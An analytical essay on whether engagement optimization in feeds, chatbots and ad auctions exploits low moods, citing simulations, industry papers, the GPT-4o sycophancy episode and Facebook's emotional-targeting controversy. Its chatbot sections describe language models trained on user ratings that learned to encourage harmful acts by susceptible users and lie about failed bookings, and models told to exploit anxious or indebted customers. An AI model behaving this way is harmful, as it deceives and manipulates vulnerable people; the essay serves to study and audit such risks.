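Reinforcement learning does find such strategies in simulations that allow them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a recommender 30 turns with each of five simulated users. Each turn, it showed a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article and earned a point if the user clicked. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random number that averaged more than 1, but capped that chance at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that heavy exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

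They trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation, with γ at 0.999. The recommender had access to its past recommendations and the clicks on them, but not to the users' leanings. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested how the user reacted to articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the remaining half it showed articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on the centrist, whose preferences it could not change.

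The recommender takes this detour because a small increase in later clicks can make up for the initial loss. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article lowers expected clicks by 0.3. With 20 turns left, the recommender recovers that loss if the article raises the chance of a click on left-wing articles from 40% to 41.5%.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation an opportunity to increase reward by polarizing users, so their result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find that opportunity, not that it exists on real platforms. The gain was also small. A simple baseline that chose sources at random for ten turns and then stuck to the best-performing one got a similar total reward. The recommender still settled on polarizing its users each time the researchers retrained it. They used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, and the deep-learning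 versions common in industry may miss it.

Their definition of exploitation is useful beyond politics. Applying it means checking whether the same training process would have made different choices if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. In the two-mood example, it clearly would have, because no optimizer would choose provoking content at any horizon if that content didn't change moods.

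### Selection without foresight

Most rankers do not plan this far ahead. But companies retrain them and choose among versions, and Krueger and colleagues showed that this process can produce the same behavior as planning. In their test, an agent either cooperates or defects on each turn. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately and gains it a full point on the next turn. With γ at 0, the agent should ignore the later point and defect, and simple learning algorithms almost always did.

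Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned myopically, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the method copied them. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant. Replacing agents more often made this more likely.

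A Q-learning agent with γ at 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. It usually repeated its previous action, so the delayed point for cooperating usually arrived when it was cooperating again. The agent then credited the point to the later action instead of the one that had earned it.

A ranker can make the same mistake. In the two-mood example, suppose that half the users have long received neutral content and half provoking content. A myopic ranker learns from everyone's logs but has no information about mood. Sessions average 17.1 minutes with provoking content and 13.6 with neutral content, so the ranker picks provoking content, even though it shortens the current session of anyone in a good mood. If the ranker could detect mood, or if engineers had assigned content at random in every session, it would pick neutral content. A company therefore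 cannot rule out the incentive just because its system has no data on how people feel.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Each article raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, and the training method amplified them only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. As a remedy, they rotated learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the cooperation test but not in the news simulation.

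A/B tests give a company a similar outer loop. Staff show two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users, keep the version with the better numbers and build the next one on top of it. Suppose two myopic rankers happen to differ in how much provoking content they show. If everyone starts in a good mood, the neutral ranker gets 12 minutes of use in the first session and the provoking one gets 10. In the second session, the neutral ranker averages 12.4 minutes and the provoking one 15, which puts the provoking ranker ahead by 25 minutes to 24.4 overall. It also wins any longer test. The company therefore selects the ranker that increases use by lowering users' moods, even though neither ranker learned to do this.

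The best-documented real case of such selection involves a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released it on April 25. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and that the company launched it because of positive signals from test users.

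In addition to selection, training may have taught the model to flatter before any A/B test began, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Users' liking for flattery does not show that the company profited from making them feel worse.

### Training on approval

A thumbs-up rewards one reply, so a chatbot that learns from such ratings is nearly myopic. It can still learn to take advantage of vulnerable people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users gave high ratings for encouragement, and the rest for sound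 advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

Safeguards had mixed results. Adding general safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But in a booking task where unfiltered training had taught the chatbot to lie about failed bookings, filtered training taught it to talk people out of booking.

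In the therapy setting, the chatbot exploited a weakness that users already had, so this was a case of timing rather than mood-shifting. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on one or two turns of conversation. They also tried up to ten turns, but that training was too unstable to show whether optimizing over longer conversations makes the problem worse. No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance how susceptible users would reward the chatbot.

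Meta has since trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to a reply, as part of the reward. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

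People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so that version of the chatbot also learned to use the word "bye" four times as often and ask about half as many follow-up questions. The reward was chosen for its link to retention, but training on it led the chatbot to end conversations. A reward's correlation with retention is thus a poor guide to what a system will do once it trains on that reward. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation rather than by type of user, so it is unclear whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently. They list retention itself among the signals to explore next.

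Instructions can lead a model to target vulnerable users without any training on engagement. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up 15 language models as shop and service assistants and told each one to steer customers towards an option it did not otherwise recommend. Fourteen complied. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Twelve of the fourteen exploited customers' distress or money troubles. The researchers tested this by comparing pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether the customer felt anxious or calm. In nine open models with a plainly stated goal, anxiety raised the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points and financial strain raised it by 10.4.

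These results show how easily a chatbot can detect when a user is vulnerable. People tell a chatbot about their distress, whereas a feed has to infer it from clicks and pauses. The results concern patterns that a business designs or buys, so they aren't evidence that engagement training produces the same behavior.

### What platforms optimize in 2026

Pinterest's current approach lies somewhere between the myopic ranker and the long-horizon planner. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that return visits are hard to optimize directly because they are sparse, come late and are difficult to trace to a particular recommendation. The company's engineers instead looked for behavior within a session that predicts return visits. They studied people who had visited on no more than one day in each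 of two weeks, about 4% of whom then started visiting on three or more days a week. People who saved images or followed one image to related ones were more likely to make this change. After adjusting for how much each person had seen, the engineers found that people who skimmed many topics were less likely to make it.

Pinterest turned these findings into three additional rewards:

- credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the rest of the session, with later ones counting less
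- a penalty for images that people open and abandon almost at once
- credit for engagement with a topic outside a person's established interests

The ranker either predicts the rewards for each image or learns from training examples weighted towards those rewards. When it predicts them separately, a search looks for weights on the predictions that keep immediate engagement steady and improve measures related to retention.

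That search is an outer loop much like the ones Krueger and colleagues studied. The reward for deeper sessions only counts what happens within a session, but Pinterest judges each change in a test of three to four weeks, which can favor changes whose effects last for days. Pinterest has also cut the time it takes to turn an idea for a reward into an experiment from about three weeks to two days. In the cooperation test, hidden incentives appeared more often when there were more candidates and faster rounds, though a company's launch process is far less mechanical than the selection in that test.

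None of the rewards favors low moods as such, and a saved recipe is a reasonable sign that someone found what they wanted. But the tests did not measure wellbeing. Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead people to return sooner. In an observational comparison, people whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes came back sooner than others, by a median of about 2.7 hours.

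Other companies judge their systems by similar measures. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new stage in the main feed of Kuaishou, whose more than 400 million daily users spend an average of over two hours a day in the app. *HGenPush* (2026) covers Kuaishou's notifications, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) covers Kwai, the company's short-video app in Brazil. *AIGQ* (2026) covers search suggestions on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

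| System | Time or sales | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, reward for deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues) | Time in app +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Kuaishou feed (*SWIM*) | Time in app +0.35% | 7-day retention +0.05% |
| Kuaishou notifications (*HGenPush*) | Time in app +0.15% | Daily users +0.18% |
| Kwai feed, Brazil (*Multi-Decoder OneRec*) | Time per device +0.37% | Users retained on day 7 +0.19% |
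| Taobao suggestions (*AIGQ*) | Orders +10.31% | 7-day retention +3.73% |

The Kuaishou feed and Kwai tests each lasted a week, and the Taobao test lasted 30 days. Taobao updates its model daily by reinforcement learning, with clicks as the reward. That reward is myopic, but each day's model learns from people whom the previous day's model has already influenced.

Some systems identify users who may be about to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on the job site Wantedly Visit that boosted these users in the lists recruiters see. The main outcome was whether they stayed away. Job-seekers probably benefit from being seen, but in a feed, similar predictions would also identify people who are trying to quit.

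### Do unhappy users leave?

A platform that looks far enough ahead may have a good reason to keep people happy, because unhappy people leave. In the two-mood example, if users have a 5% chance of leaving for good after each low-mood session and never leave in a good mood, they will have 20 low-mood sessions on average before leaving, whatever the system shows. With neutral content, they have many more good-mood sessions in between, so they spend 1,552 minutes on the platform before leaving, compared with 496 with provoking content. An optimizer that counts every future minute equally will choose neutral content.

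The objective now rewards provoking the user only at intermediate horizons, when γ is between about 0.41 and 0.91. Below that range, the optimizer gives the future too little weight to benefit from a low mood. Above it, the loss of the user outweighs the gain from longer sessions.

The length of an A/B test matters in the same way. If everyone starts in a good mood, provoking content leads in total minutes until the 21st session, when neutral content overtakes it. With one session a day, a two-week test would favor provoking content and a one-month test would favor neutral. Retention shows the problem earlier. By the seventh session, 97% of the neutral group remains, compared with 85% of the provoking group. Minutes per remaining user never show it. In the seventh session, the average is 17.1 for provoking content and 13.2 for neutral, and provoking content stays ahead because the average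 excludes the people it drove away.

Pinterest's experience supports measuring effects for longer. Its first version of the penalty on abandoned images used a one-second threshold for everyone, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Over a longer period, however, retention and engagement declined among less frequent users. The engineers halved the threshold for that group, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both frequent and infrequent users. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement on GPT-4o, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

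But HH had also done well on daily return visits, so adding that measure would not have stopped the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after some users had found a safer model cold, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of many, but the return rate also includes people who relapse.

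Departures do not always hurt a system's score either. In the news simulation, the recommender became more accurate as its audience narrowed to a single type of reader. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, users could not leave. In the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) let users quit and compared recommenders on both clicks and departures. However, Sparr deliberately rewarded some recommenders for manipulating users and does not claim that real platforms do so.

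A longer horizon therefore protects users only if low moods make them leave soon enough to affect the total. If friends, work or habit keep unhappy people on a platform, a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to keep them unhappy. Designers can also penalize preference changes that the system causes, if they can estimate how people's preferences would have changed without it.

### What an auditor needs to know

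For a given platform, knowing how long sessions last when users feel low and how often those users later leave would settle much of the argument. A company could estimate both by asking a random sample of users how they feel before a session and following them for several months. An auditor without those estimates can still use the facts below to establish whether the incentive is plausible. Pinterest's paper shows how much a company can disclose about those facts.

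| Fact | What to ask | Pinterest's published answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which responses count, and with what weights? | Immediate actions, later saves and downloads, and new interests, with a penalty for images abandoned at once |
| Horizon | How far ahead does the reward count, and is the unit a post, a session or a day? | For deeper engagement, the rest of the session |
| State features | Which inputs vary with mood? If there are none, could the system mistake the effect of a mood for the effect of content? | Past activity and interests, with separate thresholds for frequent and infrequent users |
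| Retraining | How often does the system learn from people it has already influenced, and does it make some choices at random? | Training rewards come from logs of users' daily activity |
| Launch criteria | Which metric decides, over how many weeks, and do people who left still count? Can staff block a launch that the metric favors? | Sessions with a meaningful action, time spent and active users, in tests of about a month |

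## Checking whether ads are timed to vulnerable moments

An ad system can profit from low moods it didn't cause, so an auditor can set aside whether feeds change moods. The auditor needs to check whether the system finds people's low moments, whether people buy more in them, and whether they are worse off as a result. The best-known accusation that ads are timed to low moods concerns Facebook in Australia.

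### The Facebook document of 2017

The Australian's *Facebook targets 'insecure' young people* (2017) described a 23-page document that two senior Facebook executives had prepared for one of Australia's four largest banks. The document was dated 2017 and marked "Confidential: Internal Only". It covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand: 1.9 million high school students (average age 16), 1.5 million tertiary students (average age 21) and 3 million young workers (average age 26). The newspaper reported that the youngest were 14.

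According to the report, Facebook could tell in real time, from posts, photos and other activity, when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "overwhelmed", "anxious", "nervous", "stupid", "silly", "useless" or like a "failure". The executives wrote of moments when young people "need a confidence boost", and of moments related to body confidence and losing weight. They also wrote that young people build confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements at the weekend. Clients could see the data on mood shifts if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

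Facebook first told The Australian that it had opened an investigation and would discipline staff where appropriate. The newspaper presented this as an admission that it was wrong to target children in this way, but in the words it quoted, Facebook conceded only that the research seemed to have skipped an internal review. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook later called the article's premise misleading. It said that it offered no tools to target people by emotional state, that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. Australia's eSafety office for children said it also understood the data to be anonymous and aggregated, according to Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens*, but it had spoken to Facebook first, so this is hardly an independent check.

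The document is good evidence of a sales pitch in which Facebook staff thought a bank would be interested in when teenagers feel useless. It is weaker evidence that Facebook could detect those feelings, since people who sell advertising have reason to exaggerate what their data can do. It is weaker still as evidence that ads reached teenagers at such moments, because The Australian named no campaign that ran this way and no advertiser that had bought the service. Reports by other outlets, such as RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017), relied on the same article, so they are not independent confirmation.

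"Real time" and "aggregated" may both be accurate, because staff could have classified individual posts as they came in and given the bank only totals. With totals, the bank could time its ads only crudely, such as by running them from Monday to Thursday, and could not target a particular girl when she felt worst. The Consumer Federation of America (2017) and other groups asked Facebook that May to publish the full document, which might have shown whether the executives were offering crude timing or individual targeting.

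### A former executive's testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, revived the accusation in a memoir and then before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Her prepared statement (Wynn-Williams, 2025) is about China and doesn't mention advertising to teenagers. She made her claims about ads in answers to senators, which are reproduced in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it told advertisers this was a good time to show them an ad. She added that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product.

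Wynn-Williams testified under oath, although an arbitrator had barred her from disparaging Meta, Facebook's parent company, and she said each disparaging statement could cost her $50,000. She also worked there during the years she described. But her job was in policy rather than ad engineering, and she did not explain how she knew about the deleted selfies, name an advertiser that had used them or produce a document that mentioned them. She did recall a conversation in which a business leader told her that advertisers badly wanted to reach 13- to 17-year-olds and that the company should be "trumpeting it from the rooftops". If her memory is right, this confirms a commercial interest in teenagers, which few people would doubt, but is little evidence that ads were timed to their moods.

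Senator Cory Booker later asked Wynn-Williams in writing how Facebook identified teenagers in a fragile state. In her reply, published in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she described "emotional targeting" as a general practice that was widespread throughout her years at the company. She wrote that Meta combined posts, photos, private conversations and data bought from brokers to work out a person's emotional state, then sold advertisers access to that person. Her list of data includes deleted posts but not the selfie example.

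She cited two documents in support. One was a 2016 article in the marketing press, based on Facebook research, about how brands could tap into the emotions of Australians and New Zealanders. It shows that Facebook was already promoting research on emotion to advertisers some months before the leak. The other was a patent application for inferring personality traits, such as emotional stability, from what people write. It shows that the company had considered doing this, though companies seek patents on many things they never use.

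The accusation also changed as people retold it. About 70% of the young people in the 2017 document were tertiary students or workers, yet Wynn-Williams's book describes an offer to target 13- to 17-year-olds. In a later Senate letter, the accusation was about girls of that age and included weight-loss supplements as well as beauty products.

### Messages, letters and court records

Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, sent that letter a week after the hearing and published two sets of messages between Facebook employees with it. In the first, an employee confirms that a list of research topics included young mothers and their emotional state, and later worries about a "slippery slope" because there is some behavioral targeting. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had said this chat was about a program to target ads at people in emotional distress, and Wynn-Williams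 agreed. The quoted messages don't show such a program. They concern research, and the behavioral targeting they mention ordinarily means choosing ads based on what people have done before.

In the second set, which is harder for Meta to explain, staff were discussing how to respond to The Australian. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether they really couldn't confirm "that we don't target on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

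The exchange is better evidence than either the denial or a former employee's recollections eight years later, because two senior people wrote it privately at the time and had no reason to make the company look worse than it was. Its meaning is still uncertain. Sherman may have known of a product that used feelings to target ads, or he may equally have known that ad delivery drew on so many signals that nobody could rule out such targeting.

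Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality", according to The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests*, and answered her allegations about ads by pointing to its 2017 statement. In July 2025, it sent Grassley's staff research on teenage girls that was already public. It also referred them to its policy on requests for new targeting segments (groups of users an advertiser can choose to reach), which it had updated after the 2017 article. *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025) describes these replies and notes that Meta had not disputed the accuracy of the messages.

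By then the senators had obtained, from a different source, a draft presentation of a Facebook study from 2014 of which emotions led 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 to share branded content. The presentation listed agencies and brands among its intended audience. The senators argue that this appears to contradict the 2017 statement. The study doesn't quite contradict it, because studying why young people share ads is different from having a tool for choosing when to show them ads. But the study does make it harder to treat the 2017 pitch as a lapse by a few staff in Australia.

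Later court records have not confirmed the claim about selfies. In a March 2026 letter, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) listed accusations from a plaintiffs' brief in a large lawsuit over social media and adolescents. The brief accuses Meta of aggressively targeting young users and playing down what it knew about addiction, but none of the listed accusations concerns ads timed to moods. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable in 2026 for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million, according to a lawyers' letter that Grassley (2026) published. That verdict is too broad to establish what the ad system did. Wynn-Williams has since sued Meta, but the part of her complaint that Grassley describes is about Meta allegedly watching her at a literary festival.

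These records don't mention deleted selfies, which is slight evidence against the claim, since plaintiffs with access to internal files would have had good reason to use a document about them. But their case was mainly about product design, and they may never have asked for the ad system's records. In July 2026 Grassley wrote that Meta had still not fully answered his questions about emotional targeting. For now, only one person's account supports the selfie claim.

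### Finding a bad evening without a mood label

Sherman's reply makes more sense once we separate two ways of timing an ad. The first uses an explicit label. Engineers build a model that scores how insecure each user feels, the company groups users with high scores into a segment, and advertisers pay to reach it. Facebook's denial and a policy on new targeting segments both concern this method.

The second route doesn't require the system to label a user's emotional state. The betting app began to win the auction after midnight because the model's estimated chance of a response rose as it got later. A user's recent behavior and context can also raise this estimate. Facebook could run such a system and still truthfully say that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state.

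Suppose a woman sees 100 ad slots a week, 20 of them while she is feeling low. A diet supplement company bids $20 per purchase. The chance that she buys after seeing its ad is 0.3% when she is low and 0.1% otherwise. The best rival ad is always worth 4 cents, and all the ads have equal quality scores. The system has no information about her mood, but it has learned to predict more purchases in a certain kind of late-night session. These sessions contain 60% of the slots she sees when she is low and 10% of the rest.

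| | Late-night sessions | All other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Slots while she is low | 12 | 8 |
| Slots while she is not | 8 | 72 |
| Average chance of a purchase | 0.22% | 0.12% |
| Value of the supplement ad | 4.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Winner at 4 cents | Supplement | Rival |

The supplement ad wins 20 slots a week, and she is feeling low during 12 of them. She is feeling low during 20% of all the ad slots she sees, but during 60% of those that show the supplement ad. Among 10,000 women like her, the company makes 440 sales a week, 360 of them to women who are feeling low. A system that ignored the kind of session would estimate her chance of buying at 0.14% in every session. The ad would then be worth 2.8 cents, and she would never see it.

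Whether the supplement's ads cluster in low moods depends as much on the strength of the competition as on the prediction. If the best rival were worth only 2 cents, the supplement would win every slot, and its ads would appear during low moods no more often than chance. The same would happen if the company doubled its bid to $40. An auditor who looks only at the biggest spenders could therefore miss the pattern, which is clearest in ads that win only some of the time.

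A deleted selfie could work in the same way. If girls who have just deleted a photo are more likely to buy makeup, a model that receives deletions as an input will show them more makeup ads, even if no one at the company decided to do this or told advertisers about the deletions. A list of the model's inputs would show whether this was possible. To find out whether it happened, an auditor would need delivery logs to compare the ads girls saw after deleting a photo with those they saw at similar times when they had not deleted one.

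### Telling one person's good evening from a bad one

Claims about detecting mood often conflate telling unhappy people from happy ones with telling when a particular person feels worse than usual. Timing an ad to a vulnerable moment requires the second ability, which a system can lack entirely even when its reported accuracy is high.

Suppose that, of 100 users, 20 feel low 80% of the time and the other 80 feel low 5% of the time. A system that has learned who the unhappy users are, and always labels them low and everyone else fine, will be right 92% of the time, although it cannot distinguish a good evening from a bad one for anybody. In a fair test, researchers would ask the same people how they feel at random moments over several weeks, then check whether the system does better than guessing each person's usual mood.

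The Facebook patent application concerns emotional stability, a lasting trait that an advertiser could use to decide whom to approach but not when. The weekly rhythm in the 2017 document is an average over many people, so an advertiser following it would time ads the same way for all of them. The deleted selfie is the clearest example in the case of a signal that could identify one person's bad moment. The feelings listed by The Australian may be another, if Facebook really tracked them from hour to hour, but the newspaper didn't report how often the inferences were right.

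They may not have had to be right very often. Suppose a girl feels low in 10% of the hours she spends online. She deletes a selfie in 3% of those hours and in 1% of the others, when the lighting was bad or she has a better picture. Only a quarter of her deletions then happen while she is low, so treating a deleted selfie as a sign of distress would be wrong three times out of four. But if her chances of buying are the same as in the supplement example, an ad shown in an hour with a deletion is still worth 25% more than average (0.15% against 0.12%). That could easily be enough to win an auction, so an advertiser can profit from a mood detector that is too inaccurate for a doctor to use.

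### Whether low moods make people buy

Everything so far assumes that people buy more when they feel low. Wynn-Williams told the senators that advertisers understand this. Her statement is evidence of what advertisers believe, but she cited no experiment showing that they are right.

The opposite is also plausible, since someone who feels miserable may have no energy for shopping. Suppose that a low mood halves the woman's chance of buying the supplement, to 0.05%. Her average chance is then 0.07% in the late-night sessions and 0.095% in the others, so the same auction would tend to steer the ad away from her low moods. The effect may well differ between products, with low moods making people more likely to buy comfort food and cosmetics but less likely to buy insurance.

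Sales records alone cannot show whether ads are timed to vulnerable moments. People may feel lower late at night, but they also have more time to shop then. And once a system shows an ad mostly at certain hours, more of the sales will come in those hours even if mood makes no difference.

A laboratory experiment avoids both problems by making some participants sad, for example with a film clip, and then letting everyone spend real money. It can show whether sadness changes spending, but a few minutes of sadness about a film may not affect people the way a month of loneliness does. A platform could run a more realistic test by showing the same ad at randomly chosen hours to volunteers who report their mood several times a day, then comparing each person's purchases in good and bad moods.

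Such a test needs a lot of data because few people buy after any one ad. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,800 displays in each mood. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, they would need about 430,000 in each. If a study of a few hundred people finds no effect on purchases, that is therefore very weak evidence about an auction that handles millions of displays, where even a small difference can decide which ad wins.

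Extra purchases don't show harm either, since a woman who buys running shoes on a bad evening may be glad the next morning that she did. An auditor could ask buyers a week later whether they would make the same purchase again, then compare the answers and return rates for purchases made in low moods with those for purchases made at other times.

### Using the same signals to help

A platform that can detect when a user is having a bad evening can also offer help then, such as the number of a crisis line. To make sure people in distress see the helpline, it has to reserve a place for it outside the ad auction. Suppose a helpline bids $1 per click and the woman in the example has a 2% chance of clicking in a late-night session. Its ad is worth 2 cents each time it is shown, so it loses the auction to both the supplement and the rival.

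The platform can also hold certain ads back. In the example, blocking the supplement ad during late-night sessions replaces an ad worth 4.4 cents with one worth 4 cents, a small loss. A similar rule could cover betting ads, particularly for people who are trying to stop gambling. The platform wouldn't have to diagnose anyone or guess their mood, because the rule would apply to everyone in certain kinds of session.

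Crisis support and the supplement ad may rely on the same prediction. They differ partly in whether the woman would agree to this use of her data if asked when she felt fine. Many people would agree to be shown a helpline number when they feel bad, and some already set themselves reminders to call a friend or go for a walk at those times, but few would ask for more diet ads.

It also matters what the sender gains. A crisis line has done its job if she feels better and doesn't need it again, while the supplement company earns its $20 whether or not she regrets the purchase. An online therapy company that bids for sign-ups is harder to classify. It will also find customers on bad evenings, and it may help them a lot. But if it pays only for sign-ups, the auction will favor the people most likely to subscribe, who aren't necessarily those whom therapy would help most.

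If the signal is wrong three times out of four, most of the people who get a message will be feeling fine, so the message should not harm them. A small link to a helpline is less likely to do harm than an alert to a girl's parents or school. A platform that detects distress to offer support should also keep the result out of its ad models, which would otherwise learn to use it to increase sales.

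## Checking whether a feed can change mood

Unlike timing an ad to a bad evening, shifting mood works only if the feed changes how people feel and the feeling lasts long enough to make them use the platform more. The first large test of whether feeds change feelings was a week-long experiment Facebook ran on its users in January 2012.

### The Facebook experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between friends through Facebook's main feed. The experiment altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. A word-counting program labeled a friend's post positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. By this measure, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

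The experiment had four groups, each with about 155,000 people who posted at least once that week. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative posts. Each person in these two groups had a fixed chance, between 10% and 90%, of missing any given post of that kind when the feed loaded. The other two groups were their controls, which missed a similar share of posts chosen at random. For example, someone who missed 10% of positive posts missed 4.68% of all posts, so the matching control missed a random 4.68% of all posts. The missing posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

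Kramer and colleagues then ran the same program on what the users themselves wrote, which came to more than 122 million words.

| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 points | 96.7% of control |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | 99.7% of control |

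People's own posts thus moved slightly in the direction of their feeds. A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The average person wrote about 200 words that week, so withholding positive posts led to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001 and repeats that figure in its discussion, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01. The evidence for the rise in positive words is also weaker than reported, because its test statistic corresponds to a P value of about 0.03, not the printed "< 0.003".

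The last column of the table matters more to a platform. Withholding emotional posts of either kind made people write less, and withholding positive ones reduced their writing by about six or seven words per person. This counts against the mood-shifting pattern, since the group whose posts became gloomier also gave Facebook less to show other users. A ranker trained on these data to increase posting would have learned to show more emotional posts of both kinds, especially positive ones. But the paper does not report minutes of use or return visits, which could have changed differently.

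The experiment also became notorious because users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and no outside ethics board had meaningfully reviewed the study, as the textbook section *Emotional Contagion*, from *Bit by Bit*, recounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He stood by the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow federal research rules, but he was concerned that it might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Some critics think the outcry led companies to stop publishing such experiments rather than stop running them.

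### Words are not feelings

Kramer and colleagues didn't ask users how they felt. They treated users' words as a sign of their moods, and pointed out that scores from the word-counting program correlate with self-reported wellbeing. That correlation may not hold for a change this small. For example, a person whose friends are complaining may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact but be just as pleased about it. The program also counts "happy" as a positive word in "not happy".

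The researchers argued that people weren't merely imitating what they read, because withholding negative posts led them to use more positive words, and nobody can copy a word from a post they haven't seen. This rules out word-for-word copying, but people may still have copied the feed's tone, since a feed with fewer complaints makes cheerfulness seem more normal.

Kramer and colleagues also took their results as evidence against the theory that friends' happy posts depress us, because people who saw fewer happy posts wrote less happily on average. But a woman who felt lonely while scrolling through other people's holiday photos might well have posted a cheerful picture that night, and the program that scored the posts would have rated her as happier.

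The averages could hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users had shifted by one standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average shift would still be 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook could have looked for such effects by comparing people with different histories, or by checking whether those who missed 90% of the relevant posts changed more than those who missed 10%. The published analysis gives more weight to people who missed more posts, but it does not report how the effect varied with the share of posts missed.

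### Rain in another city

Researchers who can't alter a feed need another way to separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used the weather to do this in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. The team, which included Kramer, again counted emotional words on Facebook, this time over 1,180 days in the 100 largest American cities.

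A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. The team then looked at friends in cities where it was dry. For each extra negative post caused by rain, a person's friends wrote 1.29 more negative posts in total, and for each extra positive post, they wrote 1.75 more positive ones. This is spread over all of a person's friends, so the effect on any one friend is small.

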